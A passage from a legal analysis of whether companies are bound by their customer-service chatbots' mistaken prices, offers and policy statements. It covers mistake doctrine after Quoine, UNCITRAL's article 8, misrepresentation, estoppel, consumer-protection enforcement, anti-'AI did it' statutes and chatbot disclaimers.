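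The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and had set it to take advantage of such a trader. The judges found that he had not. He had chosen the price to keep his software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had lowered it twice and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. When he saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the email showed only what he knew after the trades.

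Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the email should have decided the case for Quoine. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but would have set the trades aside in equity. He thought the court should have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority considered this test artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without reviewing the terms and had not bargained for a right to review them. Mance answered that people could often have included a contract term to cover a mistake, and that this had never stopped the common law from helping them.

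The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which is valuable on an exchange. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the Bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades. That certainty matters less in a shop, where canceling one customer's order rarely affects anyone else.

### Why the reasoning fits language models poorly

The majority's method works only if somebody chose what the program would do. Boonen could explain in court why he had picked 10 Bitcoin. Nobody at the Watsonville dealership, its chatbot supplier or OpenAI picked one dollar for a Tahoe, so no programmer's state of mind can explain that price. A deployer can make a language model nearly deterministic, so that it almost always gives the same answer to the same words, but nobody would have chosen that answer either. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop further for computers that use artificial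 intelligence and could be said to have minds of their own.

 

UNCITRAL's drafters faced the same difficulty and considered a rule under which a court would infer a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and used. According to the *Guide to Enactment*, they left the rule out because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and judges will have to identify the relevant factors in each case.

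In most chatbot disputes the customer is a person who reads the messages, so a court can examine what that person knew, as it did in Digilandmall. The gap matters when the customer also uses an AI agent. Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a color laser printer as cheaply as possible, and overnight it orders one that a shop's chatbot has mispriced at SGD 66. Under the majority's approach, the shop would have to show that whoever built or ran the AI agent meant to exploit pricing errors, and it would probably fail. Under Lord Mance's approach, the shop would probably win, because any reasonable buyer would recognize the error on seeing the order the next morning. His approach seems better suited to such purchases, because the court would not have to guess what a programmer would have thought of an AI-generated message.

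A human customer might also use the majority's distinction between terms and assumptions against a shop. The customer could argue that a chatbot that invents a discount is working as language models do, and that the shop's only mistake was to assume it was reliable. This argument should usually fail. In Quoine, the customers had placed orders to buy at the best available price, whatever it was, but a shop that installs a chatbot has not agreed to sell at whatever price the chatbot names.

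### Article 8 of the Model Law

The optional article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law avoids much of this, because a court applying it does not need to find a programmer or a mistake about a term. Under the text that UNCITRAL adopted, a customer may not rely on what a company's automated system did if both of these conditions hold:

- Foreseeability: the company could not reasonably have expected the action.
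- Knowledge: the customer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, a business bears the risk of what its system does, as UNCITRAL explains, with an exception in article 8. That article covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It does not cover a person's own mistake when using a system, such as a typing error in an online order.

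A court would judge foreseeability objectively, as of the time the system acted, and would consider the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract and the usual practice in the trade. It could also consider the information the company had about how its system worked, but might give that information less weight if the company could not readily understand it.

The rules differ in what a company must prove to escape a bad bargain:

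| Rule | What the customer knew | What else the company must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, common law | Actually knew of the mistake | The mistake concerned a fundamental term | Contract void |
| Singapore, equity | Should have known | The mistake was serious and the customer acted improperly | Court may set the contract aside |
| British Columbia | Knew or should have known | The mistake concerned a material term and enforcement would be unconscionable | Court may set the contract aside |
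| Lord Mance's dissent | Would have known at once on seeing the deal | The mistake was fundamental and no outsider's rights stand in the way | Court may set the contract aside |
| Article 8 | Knew or should have known that the company did not expect the action | The company could not reasonably have expected it | Customer cannot rely on the action |

Article 8 helps a company more than Singapore law does when the customer was merely inattentive, because it does not require the customer to have acted improperly. But a company that could have foreseen the error is better off with the common-law defense, where foreseeability makes no difference.

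### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

The Model Law does not say how surprising an action must be. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer businesses three definitions to choose from. Their text is a working draft of 28 May 2026, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. An "unexpected outcome" is an action by an automated system that:

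- falls outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system,
- the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the kind of system and its permitted purposes, or
- departs from the parameters or objectives that the system's user has set in accordance with the contract.

Suppose a wholesaler's contract with a retailer allows the wholesaler's AI agent to give discounts of up to 20%, but the wholesaler has set the agent's limit at 10%. The agent gives 15%. This discount is unexpected under the definition based on the user's settings, but not under the one based on the contract, and probably not under the one based on reasonable expectations. Under the settings definition, the wholesaler could therefore rely on a limit that the retailer may never have seen. The draft reduces this danger by requiring each party's settings to match the parameters in the contract. A discount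 of 30% would be unexpected under the definitions based on the contract and the settings, but under the one based on reasonable expectations, the retailer could still argue that everyone knows such systems sometimes exceed their limits.

The draft also offers several terms for unexpected outcomes. Under most, the business whose system produced the outcome is not bound by it, even if the other business had no reason to suspect a problem. Some require the business to object promptly, and one lets it keep the deal if it prefers. Article 8, by contrast, would not release a company from a message that the customer had no reason to doubt. Two businesses may reasonably agree to share the risk in this way, but a shopper who opens a chat window has not agreed to that. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner acknowledge that the terms would need adjusting for consumers, whom the law protects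 against unfair terms.

### Four incidents under article 8

Applying the Model Law to the incidents at the Chevrolet dealer, the British shop, BMW Toronto and Air Canada is a useful thought experiment because they differ in how much the customer knew. The law governed none of them, and UNCITRAL adopted it only after the Tahoe prank and the Air Canada ruling.

The Tahoe buyer plainly meets the knowledge condition because the buyer steered the chatbot into agreeing with everything. Foreseeability is less certain. The dealer surely did not expect to sell a car for one dollar, but screenshots of its chatbot's odd behavior were already circulating, and if the dealer had seen them, it could have expected more of the same.

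For the 80% discount, the knowledge condition was probably met by the time the ordering system rejected the code, if not earlier. A small firm that bought its chatbot ready-made may not have known that the chatbot could invent discount codes, and the allowance for technical information that a company could not readily understand would help such a firm. But by February 2026 the Tahoe incident was more than two years old, and a court might expect any shop with a chatbot to have heard of a similar incident.

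BMW Toronto would have trouble meeting either of Article 8's conditions. The dealer traced Quinn's figure to its own staff, and it is foreseeable that a system will repeat its company's wrong number. The offer was over a third higher than the dealer's later proposal, but an error of that size is much harder to spot than a printer priced at less than 2% of its list price. The offer exactly matched the customer's loan balance, which might have been a clue, but he could also have taken the match as a sign that the dealer had decided to clear his debt on a defective car. Article 8 would therefore probably not have released the dealer, although the customer would still have had to show that he accepted an offer.

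Air Canada's case is the weakest of the four. The airline knew its own refund policy, and a person may have written the wrong answer in advance. Moffatt had no reason to think the answer would surprise the airline, and the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on it reasonable. Article 8 also leaves other rules on liability in place, so Moffatt could still have claimed negligent misrepresentation.

### When a company knows that its chatbot makes mistakes

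Suppose a shop knows from its records that its chatbot gets one refund answer in 200 wrong. A customer returns a CAD 40 kettle, and the chatbot promises a CAD 4,000 refund. The customer realizes that the amount is a mistake but demands it anyway. The knowledge condition is met, but the shop may be unable to claim that it could not reasonably have expected a wrong answer, because it knew that the chatbot regularly gave them.

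The result depends on how broadly a court describes the action. The shop expected the action if it is described as "a wrong answer about a refund", but probably not if it is described as "a promise of CAD 4,000 for a kettle". UNCITRAL supports the narrower description, since it tells courts to consider the particular action in its circumstances. It also records a suggestion, made during drafting, that an action is unexpected if the company would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known of the action from the outset. On that view the shop would easily win. But almost any very bad bargain would then count as unexpected, leaving the knowledge condition as almost the only protection for customers.

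The majority in Quoine preferred a broader description of the mistake when it considered what a programmer must have known. It reasoned that programmers cannot predict the exact mistake, so it is enough that they had the type of mistake in mind. If courts treated deployers in the same way, a known error rate could defeat the defense under article 8, even against a customer who knowingly exploited the error. The narrower description is better for the foreseeability condition, because the knowledge condition already protects honest customers.

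A broad description would also punish companies for testing their chatbots, though less than it might seem. The test results would show what a company expected, but foreseeability is objective, so a company that never tested its chatbot would still have to answer for what a reasonable company would have discovered. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would likewise be evidence that the company expected errors, although it also gives customers more reason to suspect one.

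If article 8 doesn't protect the shop with the kettle, the shop has another defense, because the article leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place. The customer actually knew that the price term was wrong, so under Digilandmall any contract to pay CAD 4,000 would be void, however many errors the shop had seen before. The shop would have a harder case against a customer who honestly failed to notice an error, such as a chatbot's promise of CAD 60 for the CAD 40 kettle. It could not prove actual knowledge or improper conduct, and its own records of earlier errors might prevent it from using article 8.

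Conversely, the customer may have no reason to suspect an error that the shop could not reasonably have expected. Suppose a supplier's faulty update, which the shop had no means of anticipating, causes the chatbot to give a return period of 60 days instead of 30. Because 60 days is an ordinary period, the customer has no reason to doubt it. Article 8 would give the shop no defense, and any remedy it has would be against the supplier.

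## What do misrepresentation and consumer-protection law add?

A customer may have a claim against a company even if nothing its chatbot wrote became a contract. The claim may rest on misrepresentation, consumer statutes, or promissory estoppel, which can hold a company to a promise even if the customer gave nothing in return. Some consumer statutes make a company's statements binding, as well as forbidding misleading ones. None of these rules requires the chatbot to have had authority to make contracts.

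### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

The tribunal in *Moffatt* took its test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen (D.J.) v. Cognos Inc* (1993). Douglas Queen, an accountant, interviewed with Cognos for a managerial job on a computer project in Ottawa. Cognos described the project but did not tell him that its funding still needed head office's approval. He gave up a secure job in Calgary and moved. Within five months head office cut the project back, and Cognos dismissed him after a year and a half. The Court held Cognos liable.

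A claimant must prove five things, which the legal research service Alexi quotes from a later summary of the judgment:

1. The person who made the statement owed the claimant a duty of care, based on a "special relationship" between them.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The person who made it acted negligently in doing so.
4. The claimant relied on it, and did so reasonably.
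5. The claimant suffered a loss as a result.

A company that answers its own customers' questions will usually owe them a duty of care, as Air Canada did. A company that runs a general assistant is less likely to owe that duty to someone who asks about a university campus, because it isn't selling that person anything related to universities.

The second element is harder to prove when a chatbot makes a promise instead of stating a fact, but a promise often implies a fact. Cognos was describing future work, but it left out the present fact that the project was not yet funded. Quinn's offer of CAD 27,162.79 similarly implied that somebody at BMW Toronto had approved the figure. If nobody had, the offer was misleading.

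Negligence is the hardest element to apply to a language model. Justice Iacobucci explained, in a passage reproduced in Alexi's *The duty of care in pre-contractual negotiations*, that a company must be honest and must also take whatever care the circumstances require to make its statements accurate. Even if a deployer gives its chatbot clear documents, tests it thoroughly and reads customers' complaints, the chatbot will sometimes give a false answer. A customer who reasonably believed that answer might still lose. Air Canada lost on this point, but it had offered no evidence of care.

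English law makes this easier for customers. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a customer who made a contract with a company because of its false statement does not have to prove negligence. To avoid liability, the company must prove that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of the contract. If a chatbot made the statement and no employee had read it, the company could show that it had good reason to trust the chatbot in general, but a court might not accept this as belief in the particular answer.

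A misled customer can often also rescind the contract, which means undoing it and getting the money back, even if the company took every care. Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that a ticket is refundable. If she buys the ticket for that reason and then cannot travel, rescission gets her back the money the chatbot said she could have. Rescission is much less useful to someone in Moffatt's position, who has already taken the flight and cannot give it back.

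South African law allows a similar claim for negligent misrepresentation, and a statute bans misleading consumers. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, knew of no reported South African case that had applied either rule to a chatbot. They expect the courts there to reason much as the Canadian tribunal did.

### Promissory estoppel

Customers often care less about whether a statement was false than about whether the company kept its word. Promissory estoppel deals with promises that lack consideration. In the United States, the usual statement of the doctrine is section 90 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Applied to a company and its customer, it makes a promise binding if:

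- the company should reasonably have expected the promise to make the customer act, or hold back from acting,
- the promise did have that effect, and
- enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

A court would still have to attribute the chatbot's message to the deployer, but it would not have to find an offer and an acceptance. Suppose a shop's chatbot promises CAD 400 to a customer whose coat has fallen apart. She gave nothing in return for the promise, so she has no contract claim. But if she drops a dispute with her card company because of the promise, and it is then too late to reopen it, she has a good case for estoppel.

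She might not receive the full CAD 400, because section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires". In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a supermarket chain assured a baker that USD 18,000 would be enough to get him a store. He sold his bakery and took other steps at the chain's urging, and the chain then asked for more money. The Wisconsin court let him recover what he lost by relying on the assurance but did not treat him as though he had received the store.

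English and Canadian courts are stricter. They generally require that the company and customer already have a legal relationship, that the company meant its promise to affect that relationship and meant the customer to act on it, and that the customer relied on it. Even then, the customer can usually use the promise only as a defense, so the doctrine would not help the coat customer if she needed to sue for her CAD 400. But it could protect a borrower. Suppose a lender's chatbot tells her that she may skip her June payment, and she spends the money on a car repair. If the lender then treats the missed payment as a default, she can hold it to the promise. The lender could probably still collect the June payment after giving her reasonable notice.

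Deployers should usually fail if they argue that they cannot have intended a promise they did not know their chatbot had made. A lender making this argument might cite a 2021 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, *Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia v. Royal & Sun Alliance*. An insurer had defended a dead motorcyclist's estate for about three years before it learned that he had been drinking, in breach of his policy. The Court refused to treat the insurer's conduct as a promise to overlook a breach it did not know about. But the people suing the insurer were asking the Court to infer a promise from its conduct, whereas the lender's borrower has an express promise in writing.

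Neither version of the doctrine would have helped Giacomelli, since the dealer revoked Quinn's offer before he had acted on it.

### What Quinn's offer was worth

For breach of contract, courts normally award the value of having the promise kept, called the expectation measure. For misrepresentation, they award the reliance measure, which puts the customer where he would be if the company had never made the statement. *Casillan v. 565204 B.C. Ltd.* (2009), a British Columbia judgment that Alexi excerpts, describes this as the consistent approach in England and Canada. A customer who sues for misrepresentation therefore cannot claim the profit he expected from the bargain.

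The difference is large in the BMW case. If Quinn's texts created a contract at CAD 27,162.79 and the car was worth CAD 20,000, roughly the dealer's figure in Guessing Headlights' *How a BMW Dealer’s Mistake Showed the Pitfalls of AI Chatbots*, the expectation measure is about CAD 7,160. According to The Autopian, Quinn had presented the offer as leaving "no money owing, and no cash back". At CAD 20,000, Giacomelli would have given up the car and still owed about CAD 7,160 on the loan.

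What he could claim for misrepresentation depends on what he did before the dealer's phone call. The last two rows of this table are hypothetical:

| What the customer did before the call | Expectation measure | Reliance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About CAD 7,160 | Nothing |
| Turned down CAD 22,000 from another dealer, who will not repeat the offer | About CAD 7,160 | CAD 2,000 |
| Paid a CAD 1,000 deposit on another car, which he can no longer afford and cannot get back | About CAD 7,160 | CAD 1,000 |

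The deposit does not increase the expectation measure, because he would have paid it even if the dealer had kept its word.

The figure of CAD 7,160 is uncertain because it depends on the car's market value, and a dealer that has just withdrawn an offer has reason to put that value low. If another buyer would still pay CAD 22,000, the loss falls to about CAD 5,160. If a court treated Quinn's reply as accepting the counter-offer, which reporters put at CAD 28,000 or 28,500, the loss would rise to CAD 8,000 or 8,500.

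The consultant's prompt call therefore mattered much more to a misrepresentation claim than to a contract claim. Correcting a false statement before anyone acts on it prevents the loss, but a company cannot cancel a contract just by calling quickly. This is a good reason to have someone read a chatbot's conversations the same day rather than at the end of the month.

The reliance measure can be the larger one. Queen's employment contract allowed Cognos to dismiss him on a month's notice, so a claim to the job would have been worth little. His larger loss was the secure job he had left in Calgary. A contract claim would not have covered that loss, because keeping the promise would not have given him his old job back.

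### What regulators can punish

A customer has no claim for misrepresentation without a loss, and little reason to sue over a loss of CAD 15. A regulator can act in either case and usually has less to prove.

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) prohibits misleading consumers before, during and after a sale. A statement is misleading if it is false about something like the price or the customer's rights, and is likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the customer would not otherwise have made. The term covers decisions other than buying, such as keeping a faulty kettle because a chatbot said the return period had ended.

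In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the European Court of Justice considered an error much like one a chatbot might make. In 2010 a Hungarian cable television customer, Mr Szabó, asked his provider, UPC, what period his latest annual bill covered. UPC told him it ran until 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. He asked to end his contract on 10 February, when he thought his paid period ended, and was billed another HUF 5,243. The consumer authority fined UPC HUF 25,000.

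A Budapest court set the fine aside because a single clerical error affecting one client was not a "practice", UPC had not meant to mislead, and Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. The Court of Justice disagreed on each point. It held that one wrong answer to one customer counted as a practice, even if the error was unintentional and the extra cost small. The authority also did not have to show separately that UPC had fallen short of professional standards. The Court left the size of the penalty to national law, but suggested that frequency, intention and the harm done could be relevant.

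UPC's argument that the customer could have checked resembles Air Canada's argument about its linked page, and it failed for a similar reason. The Court added that consumers are in a weaker position than traders, particularly in what they know. Under this ruling, a shop whose chatbot gives one wrong refund answer in 200 cannot defend itself by pointing to the other 199, though it could ask for a smaller fine. The shop would have a better defense against someone like the Tahoe buyer. The directive's benchmark is a reasonably well-informed and observant average consumer, who would not believe that a new car costs one dollar.

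The directive does not affect contract law, including the rules on whether a contract exists and what effect it has. The ruling therefore did not make 10 February the end of the period Szabó had paid for, or decide whether he owed the HUF 5,243.

Since May 2022, article 11a has required EU countries to give consumers harmed by unfair practices remedies of their own, including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Each country may set conditions. In Germany, a consumer who wants damages must show that the company acted intentionally or carelessly. The consumer association that sued Aesthetify in Hamm did not have to show this, because it sought an injunction. A patient who wanted compensation for a disappointing procedure would have had to prove more, including that the false title influenced the decision to have it.

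The UK's rules against misleading consumers, which came from the same directive, are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and apply to practices on or after 6 April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces them and no longer has to go to court first. As the law firm Beale & Co explains, the CMA can decide for itself that a business has broken the law and impose a fine.

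The Competition and Markets Authority published its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what an AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. The business can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. The comparison with employees avoids most of the difficulties about authority, because a junior employee with no power to grant refunds can still mislead a customer about them.

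The CMA expects businesses to test an AI agent before launch and to have someone with suitable experience regularly review its exchanges with customers. In one of its examples, an AI agent that processes refunds sometimes overlooks the shop's extended returns policy. The shop should then quickly correct the agent's instructions or the process around it. Businesses should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It probably would have mattered to a customer negotiating with "Quinn from BMW Toronto".

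The guidance is the regulator's view of the law and does not bind courts, but a customer could also use it in a negligence claim to show what a careful company would have done. HSF Kramer, a law firm, points out that the CMA itself uses AI agents to look for breaches of consumer law. The CMA may therefore notice a chatbot's breaches without a customer complaint.

British consumers' own rights are less settled. Under regulations from 2008, a consumer could sue over some misleading practices. Remedies included undoing a recent purchase or claiming a discount of 25% to 100%, depending on how serious the practice was. The 2024 Act provides for replacement rights, as the Competition and Markets Authority noted in April 2025, but the government must make separate regulations before they can start, according to Lewis Silkin's *Get DMCC ready* (2025). In May 2025 the official text of the *Digital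 Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* still marked the new rights as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission applies a standard that it set out in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

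The Commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A chatbot that regularly misstated a shop's refund period would probably meet both conditions, because customers reasonably expect a shop to know its own rules and often consider them before buying.

Customers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Commission's power to recover money for them is also limited, since the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that a provision the Commission had relied on heavily allows only injunctions. Customers who want compensation usually have to sue under state law. Most states have consumer statutes that resemble the federal one and let individuals sue, but the conditions for suing vary considerably.

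### Laws that stop companies from blaming their AI

Two American states have passed laws against the defense that the AI was responsible. Section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter, which the legislature amended in 2026, applies to the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. A company accused of violating one of these statutes cannot defend itself on the ground that generative AI made the statement, carried out the act or helped with the violation.

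Utah's definition covers systems that are trained on data, simulate human conversation and generate unscripted output with little or no human oversight. It would not cover a chatbot that chooses from prepared answers, as Air Canada's may have done. This exclusion makes little practical difference, because a company that blamed a script would be blaming the people who wrote it on the company's behalf.

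Utah also requires a company to disclose that a customer is talking to AI, but in ordinary consumer transactions only if the customer clearly asks. A shop there could therefore give its chatbot a human name and not mention AI unless a customer clearly asks, although the CMA's guidance would require a British shop to consider whether that misled people. The fine for breaking Utah's disclosure rules is up to USD 2,500 per violation. If the Division sues, a court can also order the company to pay the money it gained from the violation to the people it harmed.

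California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is wider than Utah's rule in one respect, because it applies to any lawsuit over harm that AI allegedly caused, including one brought by a customer. It would rule out the argument the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. But a defendant can still introduce evidence that someone else was partly at fault, such as the supplier that built its chatbot.

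Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes AB 316's prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Neither state's rule creates a claim, so a customer who sues in California for negligent misrepresentation still has to prove carelessness, reliance and loss. AB 316 is also poorly suited to contract claims, because a customer who wants a company to honor a discount is not really complaining that an AI system harmed her.

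Another California law, AB 1609, will apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than USD 500 million in revenue. They will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a call back, and will face fines of up to USD 5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Customers who doubt a chatbot's promise will be able to check it with an employee more easily. This may weaken some customers' claims, because relying on a surprising promise is harder to justify if a person was available to check it.

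### Laws that make a statement binding

Some consumer statutes make a company's statements binding, which a fine cannot do. Under section 50 of the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a spoken or written statement about a trader or its service can become a term of a contract for services. The statement must come from the trader or someone acting "on behalf of" the trader, and the consumer must take it into account when deciding to make the contract or when making a later decision about the service.

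The government's explanatory notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* give the example of a customer who chooses a window fitter because he said he would install and fully finish the frames. If he only primes them and tells her to paint them herself, he has not complied with what he told her. Parliament included the rule partly because traders might otherwise argue that such statements were not contractually binding.

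Section 50's coverage of later decisions could help chatbot users a good deal. Suppose a gym's chatbot tells a member that she can freeze her membership for three months without paying, so she decides not to cancel. At common law she may have given nothing in return for this promise, so it might not bind the gym. Under section 50 the promise becomes a term of her contract if she shows that she took it into account when she decided to stay. A record of the chat followed by that decision would be good evidence. She does not have to prove that the gym was careless or that she lost money.

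The gym could argue that software that broke its instructions was not speaking "on behalf of" the trader. A court that treated the chatbot as a tool would reply that the message came from the gym itself. The gym could also rely on anything it told her on the same occasion that qualified the answer. The law on disclaimers would determine how much weight a general warning beside the chat window carries.

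If the gym charged her anyway, her remedies under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* would include repeat performance of the service and a price reduction. The natural remedy here is a reduction equal to three months' fees. This amounts to the expectation measure, because she would pay what the chatbot told her she would pay.

Section 50 would not help with a coat's return period, because the contract is for goods, which have separate rules in the Act. It would not have helped Giacomelli either, because the dealer was offering to buy his car, not to supply a service.

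Brazil's Consumer Defense Code of 1990 has a broader rule. Under article 30, any sufficiently precise information or advertising about goods or services binds the supplier that publishes or uses it, whatever the medium, and becomes part of any contract that follows. If the supplier refuses to honor it, article 35 lets the consumer choose between three remedies:

- performance on the terms of the offer,
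- an equivalent product or service, or
- cancellation of the contract, with a refund and damages.

The consumer does not need to have relied on the information or lost anything. If a Brazilian dealer's chatbot quotes BRL 80,000 for a particular hatchback that the dealer meant to sell for BRL 86,000, a customer could insist on the lower price. In Canada, she would first have to show that the chatbot's message was a contractual offer and that she had accepted it. A message that the dealer has "great deals this week" would not be precise enough for the Brazilian rule. The rule concerns what a supplier offers to consumers, so it probably would not cover an offer like Quinn's to buy a car from a consumer.

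Brazilian courts do not apply the rule to every mistake. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice refused to enforce a price for flights to Amsterdam that was far below normal because of an error in the system that loaded the fares. Customers had reserved the flights, but the companies canceled the reservations before issuing any tickets. The court reasoned that the error was gross and that consumer law also requires good faith from customers. A chatbot's 80% discount might fail for the same reason, but its promise of 60 days to return a coat almost certainly would not.

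## Can a company disclaim its chatbot's statements under present law?

Many companies put a disclaimer near their chatbot, hoping that customers will have no claim if an answer is wrong. A disclaimer is a notice or contract term saying that the company is not bound by, or not liable for, what its chatbot says. The word covers four kinds of wording with different legal effects:

| Typical wording | Legal purpose | What it leaves open |
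|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | Warns customers, which may make it less reasonable to rely on an answer | Which answers are wrong |
| "This assistant cannot change prices or policies" | Limits the chatbot's apparent authority | Whether customers can trust it to report existing prices and policies |
| "Nothing said here forms part of your contract" | Keeps the chatbot's statements out of the contract | Claims that a statement was misleading |
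| "We are not liable for errors" | Removes or limits the customer's remedy | Whether the law allows this |

A disclaimer's effect depends largely on whether the customer saw it before relying on the chatbot's answer, whether it specifically covered that kind of answer, and whether the company's conduct contradicted it. Courts have said little about chatbot disclaimers, so much of the useful English case law concerns estate agents and auctioneers.

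### What companies' terms contain

The airline Delta (2025) publishes separate terms for its AI tools, which include chatbots and its automated telephone reservations system. Delta warns that responses "may contain inaccuracies", makes passengers responsible for verifying them, and disclaims all responsibility for errors as far as the law allows. The terms do not limit what the tools may tell passengers about fares or refunds.

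Passengers accept these terms just by using the tools, so someone could ask about a refund without having read them. The warning is also general, covering every answer on every subject. Delta tells passengers not to use the answers "to inform important decisions", but it offers the tools to people booking flights. It suggests calling a reservations specialist if an answer conflicts with other official information, but this helps only passengers who notice the conflict.

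*AI Concierge Services* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis about travel booking assistants, identifies the same kind of contradiction. It argues that warnings are less convincing when a company markets its assistant as hands-free but requires the traveler to confirm every detail.

Walmart warns that its AI may produce text with "errors and omissions" and that shoppers "should review and verify" purchases, according to Attack of the Fanboy. That advice is reasonable for a shopping cart, which a shopper can check in seconds before paying, but less useful to someone who has asked about a returns policy and has nothing obvious to check the answer against.

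Faire, an online wholesale marketplace, describes its virtual assistants' responses as "suggestions for your consideration only" in terms quoted by ConductAtlas. That description fits a recommendation of which candles to stock, but not an answer about when a payment is due.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A company that only warns customers about its chatbot's statements has not refused to be bound by them. But a customer who has read the warning may find it harder to prove that they reasonably relied on a statement, as negligent misrepresentation requires, or that they reasonably believed the chatbot had authority.

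The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes statements of English law, considered chatbots in a draft statement on liability for AI. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* reports that the draft's list of relevant facts included whether users could tell they were dealing with a chatbot and whether it was well known to hallucinate. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the final statement says that a company may be liable for AI output it has adopted, authorized or held out as its own. A warning helps a company on the facts listed in the draft, but it does little to show that the company has not held out the chatbot's answers on its help page as its own.

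The Hangzhou court counted the company's warnings in its favor, while the Munich court was not persuaded by the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. A warning should count most against a customer who relies on a surprising answer, such as an 80% discount. It should count much less against one who relies on an ordinary answer, such as a 60-day return period, because the same warning appears beside every answer and does not help customers tell which ones are wrong.

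Under section 2 of the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a person's awareness of a notice excluding liability for negligence does not in itself show that they accepted the risk. That section now mainly protects business customers, and the Consumer Rights Act has an equivalent rule for consumers.

The law firm Revision Legal advises American companies that a warning about errors is no defense to a consumer protection claim if their chatbot keeps making materially false statements on which customers rely.

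### Notices that limit the chatbot's authority

A notice limiting a chatbot's authority can be much more effective than a warning, because a customer who knows of the limit cannot reasonably believe that the chatbot may exceed it. English courts have long allowed principals to publish such limits. In Overbrooke, according to isurv, the buyers claimed that auctioneers had misrepresented the local authority's intentions in a telephone call before the sale. The judge held that the notice in the auction catalog ruled out any apparent authority to make such statements.

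Estates Gazette's *Collins v Howell-Jones and another* reports that the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a house sale. In 1978 David Collins agreed to buy a dilapidated house, expecting to rebuild a two-story section at the back. The sellers' estate agents had given him plans showing that the section had once had two stories. The section had never had two stories, and a neighbor's right to light prevented him from building that high. The trial judge found that the agents had misrepresented the property, but Collins lost because the sale particulars stated that the agents had no authority to make any representation about it.

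The result was different when a seller had asked the auctioneer to speak. Estates Gazette's *Museprime Properties Ltd v Adhill Properties Ltd* recounts how a company bought three London shops at auction in 1988 for GBP 490,000. The auctioneer told bidders that the rents were still open to negotiation, but two of them were already fixed under the leases because the tenants had missed the deadline for objecting to the landlord's figures. The auction conditions included a notice much like the one in Collins. The judge thought the notice would normally have been effective, but the seller had given the auctioneer a statement about the rents to read out. He held the seller responsible for that statement and for what the auctioneer had told the buyer privately about the rents. The buyer recovered its deposit of GBP 49,000.

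A company that gives its chatbot a returns policy and puts the chatbot on its returns page is in much the same position as the seller in Finchley. It has set up the chatbot to tell customers about returns, so a general notice that "this assistant has no authority" probably would not cover a wrong answer about them. Helms and colleagues think a link inviting customers to "Chat with our Customer Smart Assistant to get your questions answered" might justify a customer in believing that the company had approved the assistant for this purpose.

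A narrower notice that the chatbot cannot change prices or policies is more likely to be effective, as long as it is true. A customer who relied on a special discount the chatbot promised would then have no claim to it. But if the company regularly honored such discounts, or let the chatbot issue working discount codes, its conduct would contradict the notice.

These cases also rest on the assumption that the person speaking is a legal agent. Collins's lawyer argued that a seller cannot make a representation and then deny having made one. One of the appeal judges rejected this argument after accepting that the agents, not the sellers, had made the misrepresentation. If a chatbot is only a tool, its message is the company's own, and the argument becomes much stronger. The company could still use a notice to show that no reasonable customer would have taken a message as a serious offer, but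 it could not so easily use one to disown a false statement about its own rules.

The difference affects which statute applies. In *Cremdean Properties Ltd v Nash* (isurv), sellers tried to rely on *Overbrooke* to defend a footnote saying they did not guarantee the accuracy of the sale particulars. Because the footnote did not deny anyone's authority, the Court of Appeal treated it as an exclusion of liability, which must be reasonable. On the tool view, a general notice that a chatbot has no authority looks more like that footnote. The distinction is not absolute even for human agents. In *South Western General Property Co Ltd v Marton* (isurv), the judge had to decide whether a set of auction conditions, one of which denied the auctioneer's authority, was reasonable.

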